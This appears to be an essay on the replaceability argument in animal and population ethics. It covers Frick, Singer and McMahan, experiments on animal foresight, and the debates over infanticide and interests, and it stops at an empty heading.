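Johann Frick gives the best-known recent defense. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), he denies that we should promote well-being, in the sense of bringing about as much of it as we can. He argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He drew a parallel with promising in his earlier dissertation, *Making people happy, not making happy people* (2014).

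Suppose the rule is that if you make a promise, you should keep it. You break this rule only if you make a promise and fail to keep it, so you comply if you make no promise at all. You therefore have a reason not to make a promise you know you will break, but no reason to make one merely because you would keep it. Now suppose a parallel rule that if you create somebody, that person's life should be worth living. You break this rule only if you create a miserable child, and you comply whether you create a happy child or nobody.

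Frick's account improves on the strict view. It condemns breeding the hens with painful joints, but it still doesn't let hen B's happiness offset the killing of hen A. Frick also aims to explain why the second of Parfit's two women should have waited, which the strict view can't do. Bykvist and Campbell criticize his account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025) but find it more plausible than earlier ones.

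Well-being may not resemble promising in the relevant way. Few people think that the world would be better if it contained more kept promises, but many, including Smart, think that it would be better if it contained more happiness. Frick introduces "state-regarding reasons" as reasons to make valuable things exist, but *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that he equivocates by later using the term to draw a different distinction. The charge matters because one can care about people for their own sake, and not as containers for happiness, while also thinking that it would be good if there were more of them. Rejecting the view of people as containers therefore doesn't show that we have no reason to create them.

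Any defender of the asymmetry also has to explain how to count the bad parts of a good life. Every child will have toothaches and disappointments. If these counted against having the child and its pleasures counted for nothing, it would be wrong to have almost any child, unless other people gained enough. So the defender must say that a child's pleasures can cancel out its pains but give no further reason to have the child, and it isn't obvious why they should stop counting at that point.

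Risk makes this harder. Suppose that a couple's child has a 99 percent chance of a life worth +50 and a 1 percent chance of a life worth −50. On the total view, the expected value of having the child is 49.5 minus 0.5, or 49. If we put the values from the asymmetry column into the same calculation, the good outcome contributes nothing and the expected value is −0.5. The couple would then need some benefit to themselves or others to justify having a child who will almost certainly be happy. Their own joy might easily be enough, but it seems strange that the child's excellent prospects can't help justify the choice. A defender could say that a good chance of a happy life can offset the risk of a bad one but gives no further reason to create the child. That would avoid the result, but the defender would have to explain why happiness counts only as an offset.

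One could instead deny the second premise. In the volume that Sebo reviews, Nils Holtug argues that we can compare existence with nonexistence and that a being can benefit from coming into existence. Opponents reply that if existing were better for you than not existing, then not existing would have been worse for you, which is absurd because you would never have existed. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Better to Be than Not to Be?*, deny that the absurdity follows. They analyze what is better for someone in terms of fitting attitudes. Roughly, somebody who cared about the miserable child for its own sake ought to prefer that it had never been born, and we can say this without saying how the child would have fared if it had never been born.

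This is a simple explanation of what is wrong with conceiving the miserable child. But someone who cared about a happy hen for its own sake would presumably prefer that it be born, so on this account hen B benefits from existing. The farmer can then claim to have harmed one hen and benefited another by the same amount. Anyone who answers the objection about the miserable child in this way needs a further reason why such benefits shouldn't make up for killing.

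### Does killing cause the new life?

According to Miguel's principle, the results of a whole sequence of actions are not consequences of any single action in it. If that is right, we could reject the replaceability argument without giving up the total view. The new hen's happiness would still be good, but it would not count in favor of killing the first hen.

He gives reasons for the principle that are unrelated to farming. Suppose you save a stranger's life, and someone else had resolved to murder a person if you succeeded. He argues that without such a restriction, the murder might make your rescue wrong, and anyone could turn your good acts into bad ones by deciding to respond to them badly. The principle also helps with the worry that we can never know what we ought to do. If you spare a pregnant woman and her descendant becomes a dictator, then under the principle the dictator's crimes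 are not consequences of what you did.

These results are attractive, but the principle as stated excludes too much. If a poisoner puts arsenic in a teapot and the victim drinks the tea, the death results partly from the victim's own actions, so the principle implies that it is not a consequence of the poisoning. One might try to exempt the actions of people who don't know what they are doing, but then one would need to explain which later actions break the connection.

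The clearest test is a single act that both kills and creates, such as pressing a button that painlessly kills one hen and starts a machine that hatches and raises another without further human help. Miguel considers such a button and replies that somebody had to set the machine up, so the new hen's life still results from a sequence of actions. But the first hen's death results from the same sequence. If building the machine beforehand prevents the new life from being a consequence of pressing the button, it should also prevent the death from being one, and then pressing the button would not have the bad consequence that needed offsetting. If we instead treat the machine as part of the circumstances in which somebody presses the button, as we treat a loaded gun when somebody pulls the trigger, both the death and the new life are consequences of the press.

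We can also remove the machine. Suppose food on an island is so scarce that a doe will conceive only if an older deer dies. A hunter shoots the older deer, and a fawn is born the next year. Nobody has bred or raised it, so unless mating deer count as agents in the relevant sense, the only action is the shot, and Miguel's restriction excludes nothing. It would be odd if a hunter could appeal to the fawn's happiness when a farmer in otherwise similar circumstances could not appeal to a calf's. On the prior-existence view neither of them can, because the fawn and the calf would exist only as a result of the killing.

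## Singer's view: only beings without self-consciousness can be replaced

The total view implies that a hen and a hermit can both be replaced, while the prior-existence view implies that neither can. In successive editions of *Practical Ethics*, Singer tried to defend a position between the two, on which a new life could make up for the death of a merely conscious being but not for the death of a person.

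Singer compares sleep with death and replacement. Suppose that a fish is merely conscious, as Singer once thought. It falls asleep with no desires about tomorrow and wakes with no sense of having lived before. Now suppose that someone painlessly kills the fish during the night, and that another fish, which would not otherwise have existed, begins its life in the morning. Singer argues that the two nights are alike as far as the fish's awareness goes. In both, one run of experience ends and another begins, and nobody was looking forward to the second. He concludes that for merely conscious beings birth and death "cancel each other out".

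A student who goes to sleep has desires about the future, and Singer mentions finishing her studies, having children and simply going on living. Killing her in the night frustrates all of these desires, and the birth of another person satisfies none of them, because she wanted to finish her own studies and live her own life. Singer also uses a test that Hare favored, which is to imagine being each individual in turn. We find no desire that a painless death would frustrate when we imagine being the fish, but a great many when we imagine being the student.

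The comparison with sleep isn't enough to show that a fish can be replaced, because a student who dies in her sleep doesn't notice anything either. Unlike the fish, she had desires for the future before she fell asleep. The argument therefore needs the premise that death is bad for a being in a way that another's birth can't make up for only if it frustrates a desire. Someone who thinks death is bad for the fish because it loses the happiness it would have had will reject this premise.

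The philosopher David Sztybel made this objection in a comment on Singer's chapter. A vet gives a dog an anesthetic before surgery, although the dog doesn't know what an anesthetic is, so we already act for animals' future good without asking whether they have thought about it. Sztybel argued that more happy years are in an animal's interest in the same way. Singer replied that an animal without future-directed desires can still want to escape its present pain, which is why we should use the anesthetic. He added that he didn't think dogs lacked such desires. His reply doesn't quite answer Sztybel, since the vet acts before the pain starts. But Singer could have added that the dog will be there to feel the pain if the vet does nothing, whereas a dead fish won't be there to miss the happiness it would have had.

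Singer also doubted that a merely conscious being has an interest in continuing to live, any more than a possible future being has an interest in coming into existence. This claim is central to his view, and many people will find it hard to believe, because a living fish, unlike a possible one, already exists.

### Two kinds of value

Preference utilitarianism on its own would imply that killing the fish was no loss, so nobody would need to replace it. McMahan finds this highly implausible, and Singer avoided it by giving happiness *preference-independent value*, meaning that it is good whether or not anyone wants it. Killing the fish destroys some of this value, and an equally happy new fish restores it. Killing the student destroys her future happiness too, but it also frustrates her desire to live, and Singer held that a new person's happiness could not make up for that.

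A being can be replaceable and still matter morally. Singer held that a merely conscious being's pain matters as much as equal pain in a person, so a fish's lack of foresight would not excuse keeping it in a filthy tank.

Singer's protection for persons rests on what they want, so it can apply even when a person has little happiness ahead. Allegri points out that if a hermit will have more misery than happiness but still wants to live, a hedonist has no direct reason against killing him secretly and painlessly, whereas a preference utilitarian does. The protection can also lapse when a patient with an incurable illness has made a settled decision to die, because that desire counts in favor of ending the patient's life. Singer (2011) uses this to defend voluntary euthanasia in *Practical Ethics*.

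### How Singer's position changed

Singer has defended the line between persons and merely conscious beings on several grounds, and he may no longer accept it. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, in 1979, he suggested applying the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior-existence view to persons. This gives the result he wanted about hens and hermits, but it has trouble with merely conscious beings who become persons. Suppose a couple know that any child of theirs would suffer constantly and die at ten. On a natural reading of Singer's suggestion, the total view counts the pain of the child's first year or so as a reason against conceiving. The prior-existence view applies after that, and it ignores the remaining years because the child is by then a person whose existence depended on the couple's decision. Most of the child's suffering would not count, just because the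 child had become more aware of it.

Singer withdrew the suggestion in the second edition, in 1993. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), he now thought preference utilitarianism distinguished the two kinds of being sharply enough for one version of utilitarianism to cover both. By then he also had a reply to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had asked why satisfying new desires couldn't make up for frustrating an existing one. On Singer's debit model, creating a desire opens a debt, and satisfying the desire only cancels that debt.

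By the third edition, in 2011, Singer was less sure. He wrote in the preface that the passages on replacement had left him "in the greatest philosophical uncertainty" of any in the book, and that he no longer trusted an answer based solely on preferences. He therefore explicitly included value that doesn't depend on preferences in his theory. He also came to see the moral considerations that separate self-conscious beings from others as a continuum, though he thought the criminal law might still need a clear boundary. How wrong it is to kill a being now depended partly on how self-aware it was, how far ahead its desires reached, and how central those desires were to its life.

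Soon afterward he gave up preference utilitarianism. In his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (Singer 2025), he recalls that his doubts began around the time the third edition was due at the publisher, and he gives this as his excuse for that edition's awkward combination of two theories. Discussions with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek while they were writing their 2014 book persuaded him that hedonistic utilitarianism was the most defensible form of utilitarianism. He had also come to think that ethics is objective. Previously he had followed Hare, who held that moral judgments are prescriptions we must be willing to apply to everyone and derived preference utilitarianism from that.

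The conversion to hedonism removes Singer's reason for drawing the line where he did. For a hedonist, the student's wish to live is not in itself a reason against killing her. Frustrating that wish matters only if it makes somebody feel worse, and after a painless death in her sleep she feels nothing. She probably has far more happiness ahead of her than the fish, so she would be harder to replace, but that is only a difference in amount. Whether she can be replaced at all now depends on the choice between the total view and the prior-existence view, and neither view gives a hedonist a reason to limit replaceability to beings without self-consciousness.

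Singer hasn't clearly settled on one of these two views. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), he was less sure than in 1975 that it is nonsense to speak of benefiting a nonexistent being, since the case of the miserable child suggests that we can harm one. But he was still unsure whether it is good to create happy beings, and whether this can justify killing them. If creating happy beings isn't good, a new fish can't make up for a dead one, and no being is replaceable. In the 2025 foreword, at 79, he left it to younger philosophers to answer his critics.

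### Human beings on the other side of the line

Singer's criterion applies to humans as well as other animals. If fish are replaceable because they have no desires about the future, then so are humans who have no such desires. Singer accepted this implication and used it to challenge people who defend meat eating by appealing to replaceability, since most of them would not want to apply the argument to humans.

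Singer asks us to imagine that parents can have their newborn child cloned so that the clone can later serve as an organ donor. The clones develop in artificial wombs, and scientists alter them as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond those of infants. They grow up away from the parents, who might otherwise become too attached to use their organs. They live like happy, well-cared-for babies until they are painlessly killed so that their hearts can be transplanted. The payments for the organs fund the next generation of clones.

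Some Buddhists in this story refuse to use the clones. A modern Leslie Stephen could tell them that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clone, and that if everyone were Buddhist, there would be no clones. Singer argues that this reply is exactly as good as the argument about the pig and the demand for bacon. Anyone who accepts one and rejects the other has to find a relevant difference besides species.

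Killing the clones for their hearts would horrify most people even if the clones' minds stayed infantile without anybody's intervention, so the case doesn't depend on whether the scientists wronged the clones by stunting them. It is also doubtful that they did, because they altered embryos, which had no experiences or desires, and would not have created these clones for any other purpose. The philosopher Stephen Clark, another commentator on Singer's chapter, thought the clones would obviously be injured, though by their use rather than by their conception. That is a reasonable reaction, but it applies equally to the pig, and Clark would apply it to both. The case is therefore a problem mainly for people who find the clones' deaths appalling and the pig's acceptable.

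A more realistic case involves an infant with hemophilia, a condition in which the blood does not clot properly. His mother planned to have two children, and her first is healthy. Caring for the infant would leave her unable to cope with a third child, but if he died, she would have another. Singer accepted that life with hemophilia is well worth living. Suppose that this infant has 50 units of happiness ahead of him and the next child would have 60. Replacing him would be a gain of 10 on the total view, if nobody else was worse off, but a loss of 50 on the prior-existence view.

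Singer had no reason to give priority to a newborn's future desires, even though a newborn, unlike a fish, will normally become a person. The infant doesn't yet want to grow up, and whether his future desires or the next child's come to exist depends on whether he survives. McMahan thinks that even a newborn has a weak interest in his own future, which would have some moral weight.

Singer knew that many people would reject this application of the argument. In the passage reproduced in Peped's *Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability* (2012), he replies that we already treat some members of our species as replaceable. Many couples have prenatal tests, end a pregnancy if the fetus has a condition such as hemophilia, and then conceive again. He adds that a newborn is no more self-conscious than a fetus shortly before birth.

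The comparison is fair with regard to the fetus's mind. But a pregnant woman has a claim over her body that she no longer needs to exercise once the baby is born and others can care for it. One can defend her right to an abortion on that ground without thinking the fetus or the infant is replaceable. The comparison is harder to answer for people whose reason for defending selective abortion is that the next child will have a better life.

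### The public reaction

According to McMahan, people vilified Singer for what he said about fetuses and newborns, not for what he said about animals. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, organizers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland canceled lectures and conferences they had invited him to, and protesters disrupted university courses that used his book until the teachers abandoned the courses. When he tried to speak in Zurich in 1991, a man jumped onto the stage, tore off Singer's glasses and stamped on them. In 1999, after Princeton appointed him to a chair, protesters blocked the entrance to its main administrative building, and he and the university's president received death threats. Steve Forbes, a trustee who was then running for U.S. president, said he would give the university no more money while Singer was there.

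Singer writes that many of the protesters were misinformed about his views. Disabled adults and older children who are aware of themselves are persons, for instance, so his argument about replacing infants doesn't apply to them. But he grants that the protesters were right to say his book breaks taboos. One was the German taboo, since the Nazi era, on asking whether a life might be too miserable to be worth living. Another, which he considers more fundamental, was the taboo on comparing the value of human and animal lives. The Nazis had murdered disabled people and called it euthanasia, so it is not surprising that Singer met with anger in Germany for calling some disabled infants replaceable, even though he was defending parents' choices, not a state program. Pauer-Studer, in *Peter Singer on Euthanasia*, considers some forms of the protest clearly unacceptable but thinks the hostility was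 at least understandable.

Some critics dispute Singer's factual assumptions. In a radio interview he said that a severely disabled child could rob its parents and siblings of happiness, that a later child might have a better life, and that the question was one of "one life or a different life". A writer for Holland Bloorview, a children's rehabilitation hospital in Toronto, complained that he ignored the research on such families, including what they find rewarding. This objection is serious because the argument depends on how well such children and their families live, and a philosopher who guesses at this from outside may easily get it wrong. But it would not satisfy those who think it wrong to replace an infant even if the next child would be happier, who have to reject Singer's use of self-consciousness to decide who can be replaced.

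### Which animals think about the future?

In 1979, Singer placed fish, reptiles and perhaps birds among the merely conscious. Whether he was right depends on whether an animal can want something for a time when its present urges have passed. A dog that fetches its lead is thinking about a walk, but it may only want to go out now. People, by contrast, buy food for dinner when they aren't hungry.

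Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, tested birds that bury spare food and dig it up later. Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds* describes the procedure. Each bird lived in a chamber with a room on either side. On some mornings the experimenters shut the bird for two hours in one room without breakfast, and on other mornings they shut it in the other room, where there was food. During this training they ground the food to a powder so that the birds could not store it. Then, one evening, they gave eight jays whole pine nuts to store wherever they liked. The birds preferred the room where they had learned to expect no breakfast. In a second experiment, they tended to store a particular food in the place where it would not be available the next morning.

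The evidence for planning is where the jays put the nuts, not the fact that they stored them, because jays store things by instinct and will even hide stones if they have no food. The birds couldn't store anything during the training, so they had not simply learned that storing food in the hungry room brought a reward. But the sight of that room may have reminded them of being hungry and so prompted them to store food there, without any thought of the next morning. Or they may have an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food evenly, so that they put it wherever they have found little of it before. Such a tendency would explain both experiments.

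Singer relies on a different experiment with scrub jays. A jay that has just eaten its fill of pine nuts would normally rather store something else, such as kibble. The experimenters let one group of jays fill up on pine nuts and store food, and then fed them kibble just before they could get at their stores. These birds stored pine nuts, even though they had just eaten their fill of them. They seemed to anticipate that by the time they opened their stores, they would be tired of kibble and want nuts again. A tendency to spread food evenly doesn't explain this choice. But the jays went through the routine more than once, so they may have learned which food was worth storing. The two experiments support each other to some extent, since the simplest rival explanation of each is harder to apply to the other.

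A later study of an ape has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Mathias Osvath observed Santino, a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo, who over a decade regularly gathered stones in the morning and threw them at visitors hours later. Santino also knocked on the concrete in his enclosure to find thin places, broke pieces off and added them to the pile. He was calm while collecting the stones and collected none in winter, when the zoo was closed to visitors. Breaking up concrete seems unlikely to be instinctive. But the study covered only one chimpanzee and wasn't a controlled experiment, and Santino might have begun by finding a stone in a convenient place and built the habit from there.

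The evidence about pigs matters more for the meat trade, though it covers a shorter time. Experimenters showed a pig where to find food and then put it with a heavier pig that didn't know. According to Allegri, the smaller pig stayed away from the food until the larger one was out of the way. Singer takes this as evidence that pigs can plan ahead and can tell what another pig knows, and he asks, "Are we turning persons into bacon?" The pig might also have learned, from losing food before, to avoid eating when a heavier pig is near. Even if Singer's interpretation is right, the pig was only waiting for a meal, which is much less than wanting to be alive next year, but it did put off eating so that it could get the food later.

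Chickens can also wait for a larger reward. In one experiment, hens could peck one key for three seconds of food after a two-second delay, or another for twenty-two seconds of food after a six-second delay. They preferred the longer wait. If foresight of any length makes a being a person, six seconds might be enough, and very few farm animals would be replaceable.

Singer also considers the mirror test, in which researchers put a spot of dye on a sleeping animal where it can see the spot only in a mirror. If the animal later looks in the mirror and touches the spot, it presumably recognizes itself. Great apes, elephants, dolphins and magpies can pass, as can most children by eighteen months. Dogs don't, perhaps because they rely more on smell. An animal could recognize its body in a mirror without having any desires about next week, or have such desires and still fail to recognize itself,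 so this is the wrong test for Singer's purposes.

Some philosophers set a higher standard. Varner thinks that a person must be able to tell a story about their own life, which requires language. He calls animals that have some self-awareness but can't tell such a story "near-persons". The British philosopher Roger Scruton argued that a cow's early death is not a tragedy in the way that a human being's is, because there is nothing a cow hopes to achieve, whether it lives for one year or ten. Singer grants that the difference is real. Even apes that have learned sign language don't discuss plans for the distant future, and a jay, as far as we know, hides food only for the next day.

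This is why he turned to degrees. For cases of real doubt, he also proposed following the deer hunters' rule of not shooting at something moving in the bushes if it might be another hunter. Applied to farms, the rule leaves little room for replacement. By 2011, Singer thought that pigs could plan, urged caution about excluding chickens, and considered fish too varied to judge as a group. His view still allows us to replace merely conscious animals, but he could no longer say with confidence that the animals people usually eat are merely conscious.

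### The cow on its way to better grass

The philosopher Lori Gruen argued that even a cow has desires about the future, and that we don't need a clever experiment to see it. In her comment on Singer's chapter, she described a cow that starts to walk toward a greener part of the pasture. If somebody painlessly kills the cow on the way, its desire to get there is never satisfied. Gruen inferred that any desire that takes time to satisfy gives an animal an interest in staying alive, even if the animal has no concept of life or death. A puppy that wants to be cuddled has such an interest, and so does a human infant.

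This is a good objection, because the cow may have a desire that death could frustrate even if it has no idea of its own future. Singer had originally moved too quickly from the lack of that idea to the lack of any such desire. In a reply published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he agreed that the difference between the two kinds of being isn't clear-cut. He accepted that the kind of foresight Gruen described is a reason to think painless killing wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its future.

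A farmer could try to get around the objection by waiting. If the cow wants only to reach the greener grass, the farmer can let it arrive, eat and fall asleep before killing it. The cow might then have no desire left to frustrate. Gruen said that how long animals' desires last is an empirical question, and the answer matters here because killing the sleeping cow would still frustrate any desire that lasts through sleep.

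However, we don't usually think that people lose their desires when they fall asleep. The sleeping student still wants to finish her degree, in the sense that she wanted it last night and will want it when she wakes. Gruen pointed out that animals seek out some companions and avoid others. If a cow looks for the same companion every morning, it seems arbitrary to say that the student keeps her desire while she sleeps but the cow doesn't. Singer could answer that the student has thought about her degree as something in her future, whereas the cow only feels a new attraction to the same companion each day. That may be true of some animals. But if the cow's attachment does last through the night, then killing it in its sleep frustrates a desire, and another cow's happiness can't replace what it wanted, just as another student's degree couldn't replace what the first student wanted.

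## McMahan's view: strong interests and a constraint against killing protect persons

If replaceability depends on what a sleeping cow still wants, it is very hard to determine. McMahan bases his view on interests instead of desires. In his sense, a being has an interest in a future good if it has a stake in getting that good, even if it has never thought about it. A newborn can therefore have an interest in growing up, but McMahan thinks this interest is very weak, while a normal adult's interest in continuing to live is very strong. He adds a *constraint against killing*, which forbids killing even when it would produce more good overall. He combined the two in his December 2025 article on replaceability, though he had defended parts of the view since his book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002).

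### How strong an interest is

The strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be when it came and on how closely the being is now psychologically connected to itself at that later time. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023), McMahan's examples of such connections include an experience and the later memory of it, a desire and its later satisfaction, and a belief or character trait that persists.

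McMahan thinks connections matter even though the fetus and the later adult are the same individual. His reason comes from a case of Parfit's. A man is dying, and his two identical brothers have lost their cerebral hemispheres. A surgeon transplants one of the man's hemispheres into each brother's head. People can survive with one hemisphere, so if only one transplant had taken place, the man would have survived it. But two people wake up, and he can't be both of them. Parfit concluded that the man ceases to exist but keeps most of what matters in survival, because he is related to each of the two almost as he would have been to his own later self. If that is right, we have reason to care about our futures because of these relations, not because of identity. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, the relations come in degrees.

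McMahan disagrees with Parfit about whether being replaced by a perfect replica would be as good for you as ordinary survival. Parfit thought it would be, if somebody painlessly destroyed your body and made the replica at the same moment. McMahan requires the connected mental states to belong to the same working brain, so on his view you would have no self-interested reason to look forward to the replica's life, however exactly it resembled you.

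He also thinks that a being with no psychological connections to its future can have some stake in it. He supports this with a thought experiment from Bernard Williams. Suppose you learn that over the next hour someone will erase all your memories, beliefs, desires and character traits, while your brain stays conscious throughout, and will then torture your body. It seems rational to fear the torture, even though continuous consciousness will be your only link to the victim. According to McMahan, a conscious fetus has this one link with the adult it may become, and a newborn has only slightly more.

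The case supports less than it may seem to, because it involves great pain that comes at once, whereas a newborn that dies mostly loses good things that are years away. If your tormentors promised instead to send your body on a delightful holiday in ten years, you probably wouldn't look forward to it much. McMahan himself says that continuous consciousness alone gives us much less reason, if any, to care about future benefits, especially distant ones.

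### The problem of numbers

McMahan gives no figures, but invented ones make the structure clearer. Suppose we score connection from 0 to 1 and multiply the score by the future good.

| | Future good | Connection | Strength of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Newborn | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |

McMahan weighs these interests against our reason to create happy beings, which he thinks is weaker. He is willing to call this reason *impersonal*, because it doesn't depend on the interests of anyone who exists. Suppose creating a life of 80 units gives us an impersonal reason of 8, a tenth of the good involved. This outweighs the newborn's interest of 4 but not the person's interest of 40, so one new life could replace the newborn but not the person.

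But killing the newborn also prevents its own future happiness, which has impersonal value too. At the same rate, its 80 units add 8 to its interest of 4, so one equally happy successor no longer makes up for the killing. This fits McMahan's statement that the reason not to kill an infant is stronger on his view than on Singer's. He mainly has in mind infants whose lives would be unusually short or poor because of a congenital condition, when the infant and the next child can't feasibly both live.

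Singer's infant with hemophilia has 50 units of happiness ahead of him, and the next child would have 60. On these figures, the reasons against killing him come to 7.5 (5 for the happiness and 2.5 for his interest), and the reason to create the next child comes to 6. If a much worse condition left him only 20 units, the reasons against killing him would come to 3, and the reason to create the next child would outweigh them.

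The same calculation makes it harder to defend killing pigs for bacon. Suppose pig A has 8 units ahead and a connection of 0.2 to its future. The reasons against killing it come to 2.4, and the reason to breed an equally happy pig comes to 0.8. The killing would therefore have to make room for three new pigs. One equally happy successor would be enough only if the animal had no connection to its future.

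For the person in the table, five new lives of 80 units give a reason of 40 and six give a reason of 48. The person's interest is 40, or 45 if we add the impersonal value of the lost happiness, so six replacements outweigh it either way. If each new life counted for only a thousandth of a unit, a little over 40,000 of them would outweigh the interest of 40. As long as new lives count for something and we can add them together, enough of them will outweigh any one person's interest.

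This is one of McMahan's reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism. The prior-existence view would solve the problem, but he rejects it, partly because of the case of the miserable child. He also rejects Singer's debit model.

### Why interests are not enough

The constraint protects anyone who hasn't made themselves liable to be killed, for instance by attacking somebody. It forbids killing the person in the example even to make six happy lives possible. It also protects people whose interest in living is weak. An old woman with 5 units of happiness ahead and a connection of 0.9 has an interest of 4.5. Without the constraint, the reasons against killing her would come to only 5, even counting the impersonal value of her remaining happiness, and a single new life would outweigh them. If interests were all that protected us, we would become easier to replace as we aged.

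In *Suffering and Moral Status* (2021), McMahan describes a case in which comparing interests alone would favor killing a person over killing a pig. A 20-year-old needs an organ transplant within twelve hours to survive. The surgeons could take the organ from a young pig that would otherwise live for ten more years. Or they could secretly kill a patient who has only days to live, has no friends or relatives, and has refused to give up his life. The human organ is slightly more likely to work, and the pig has the stronger interest in living, even allowing for its weaker psychological connections. McMahan still thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, because the patient has a higher *moral status* and is owed a respect that doesn't depend on how much good life he has left.

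A utilitarian might reply that hospitals where surgeons secretly kill patients would soon frighten everyone, and that we can't help letting this affect our judgment of the case. But this reply appeals to other people's fear instead of the wrong done to the patient, as Bentham did in his account of murder. McMahan's explanation fits better with the thought that the patient himself would have a complaint.

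Status depends on psychological capacities, and McMahan thinks the constraint grows stronger as status rises. The lowest status belongs to what he calls *unconnected individuals*, which feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires or expectations. Some simple animals may be like this. In *Early Death and Later Suffering* (2019), he says such beings really are "just containers for pleasure and suffering", a description that critics of utilitarianism reject for persons. No constraint protects them from a painless death, though their suffering still matters. A weak constraint protects animals with somewhat higher capacities. It might forbid killing one such animal to save another whose interest in living is only slightly stronger, but allow killing one to save two.

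McMahan has become more willing to call beings replaceable. In 2008 he denied that creating a new individual could make up for frustrating another's interests by killing it. In 2021 he thought only unconnected individuals were replaceable, and in 2025 he extended the claim to newborns and to animals that have interests and some moral status. Part of the change is in what he means by "replaceable". In 2021 he called a being replaceable if it made no difference whether it lived or another took its place. In 2025 he used Singer's sense, in which killing a being can be permissible if a new life offsets it. Someone could regret a pig's death for the pig's own sake and still call the pig replaceable in this second sense.

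### Irreplaceable in practice

McMahan believes that sufficiently strong reasons can override any constraint, including the one against killing, so replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions. He thinks it may be enough if this never happens in practice.

To see what he concedes, suppose the constraint forbids killing a person unless the reasons in favor have a combined strength of at least 8 million. Then 125,000 new lives, which would provide a reason of strength 1 million, would be far too few, but a million new lives would be enough. No ordinary killing makes a million happy lives possible, so the constraint would protect everyone we know. But the claim that persons are never replaceable in practice is then partly a prediction about how many lives one killing could make possible. If that number rose, the same moral theory would give the same person less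 protection.

McMahan could have avoided this concession without making the constraint absolute. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), he described a constraint that allows killing an innocent person only to avert a vastly greater harm to other innocent persons. Failing to create somebody harms nobody, so under that rule we could kill one person to prevent a catastrophe but not to make room for new happy people, however many. McMahan would then have to explain why new happiness, which he thinks gives us a real reason to act, should count for nothing here. Perhaps only somebody with a claim to our help can justify the sacrifice of somebody else, and merely possible people have no such claim.

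### Is an infant's death too small a loss?

According to a review in the Times Literary Supplement, McMahan's account implies that dying a day after birth is much less bad than dying at thirty-five, even though the infant may lose twice as many good years. Many parents would find this impossible to believe. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005) proposes instead that death harms nearly everyone to much the same degree, because everyone loses the same basic powers of a living human being. On this view, an infant's death is as great a harm as an adult's, though the adult might suffer the greater misfortune.

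McMahan replies that the more familiar alternative, which measures the loss only by the good life that death prevents, has worse results. It implies that the worst time to die is just after we begin to exist. He thinks we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably near the end of the period between 22 and 28 weeks of pregnancy. On that measure, the death of a 28-week-old fetus would be worse for it than a teenager's death is for the teenager, which McMahan finds very hard to believe. He adds that even most opponents of abortion are far less troubled by miscarriages, which end more than a quarter of pregnancies, than by the deaths of children.

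This is persuasive about a fetus but less so about a newborn, whom most people mourn as a child. In *Infanticide* (2007), McMahan argues that birth can't make that much moral difference. Some infants are born at about five months and survive, while other pregnancies last more than nine, so a newborn can be less developed than a fetus. He imagines an orphaned, very premature but healthy newborn whose organs could save four three-year-olds. Most people think killing the newborn would be wrong. He compares this with a woman in her sixth month who has an abortion so that surgeons can use the fetus's organs to save her three-year-old and three other children. Most of his students called this abortion wrong when he presented it alone. But when he first asked them about a woman who aborts a similar fetus to avoid moderate chronic pain, most thought both abortions permissible.

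Someone who condemns killing for organs in all these cases must also explain why surgeons may kill a chimpanzee to save a child. The chimpanzee's mind is more developed than the newborn's, and McMahan argues that neither the newborn's species nor its potential gives it a higher status. He concludes that there are "no easy options". His argument shows that common beliefs about newborns, fetuses and animals conflict, but not which of them we should give up. Someone who is more confident that killing the newborn is wrong than that killing the chimpanzee is permissible could reasonably extend the constraint to both.

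John Broome objects that, looking back as an adult, he can see that dying as an infant would have been a great loss to him. McMahan answers that if Broome had died then, no adult Broome would have existed to have an interest in having survived. And if such an interest counted against letting an infant die, a similar interest in having been conceived would count against contraception.

Prenatal injury is harder for McMahan's view to explain, because if a fetus has almost no stake in its future, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't injure it painlessly. McMahan first answered that the injury frustrates strong interests the fetus will have as an adult. This requires some way of adding up interests held at different times. *stacking time relative interests* (2019) points out that if we count them all, a 40-year-old's death would be much worse than a 20-year-old's even when each loses twenty years,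 because the older victim has had an interest in those years for longer. The post proposes counting only the strongest interest a person ever has in an event.

But McMahan came to think that his answer often fails for another reason. Suppose a woman refuses supplements that would have prevented her daughter's spina bifida, a defect of the spine. The daughter grows up to have a different partner, friends and work than she would have had without it. She may have no reason to regret the injury, since most of what she cares about would be missing from the other life. McMahan now thinks that causing such an injury is much like creating a less fortunate person instead of a more fortunate one. He infers that creating the less fortunate person is more seriously wrong than people usually suppose. He admits that his view still conflicts with the common belief that causing the injury is worse.

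Tim Campbell raises an objection about consistency. McMahan discusses Campbell's case of two newborns and three possible outcomes in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* (2019).

| | Alex | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies as a newborn | Lives to 80 |
| Y | Lives to 30 | Lives to 80 |
| Z | Lives to 70 | Dies as a newborn |

Y seems better than X, since Alex gains thirty years and Ben loses nothing. If a young adult's death is much worse than a newborn's, Z is better than Y. But X is better than Z, because one newborn dies either way and the survivor lives ten years longer in X. These three judgments form a cycle.

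McMahan accepts the circle. If only Y and Z are possible, Alex will reach 30 whatever we do, and he will then have a strong interest in living to 70. If X is possible too, Alex may die before he has any strong interests, and McMahan thinks we should choose Y. So on his view we should choose Z when the only options are Y and Z, but Y when X is added, even though we won't choose X. This is a considerable drawback. But if we avoided it by giving up the judgment about young adults, we would sometimes have to save a newborn and let a 30-year-old die.

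### Does graded status threaten equality?

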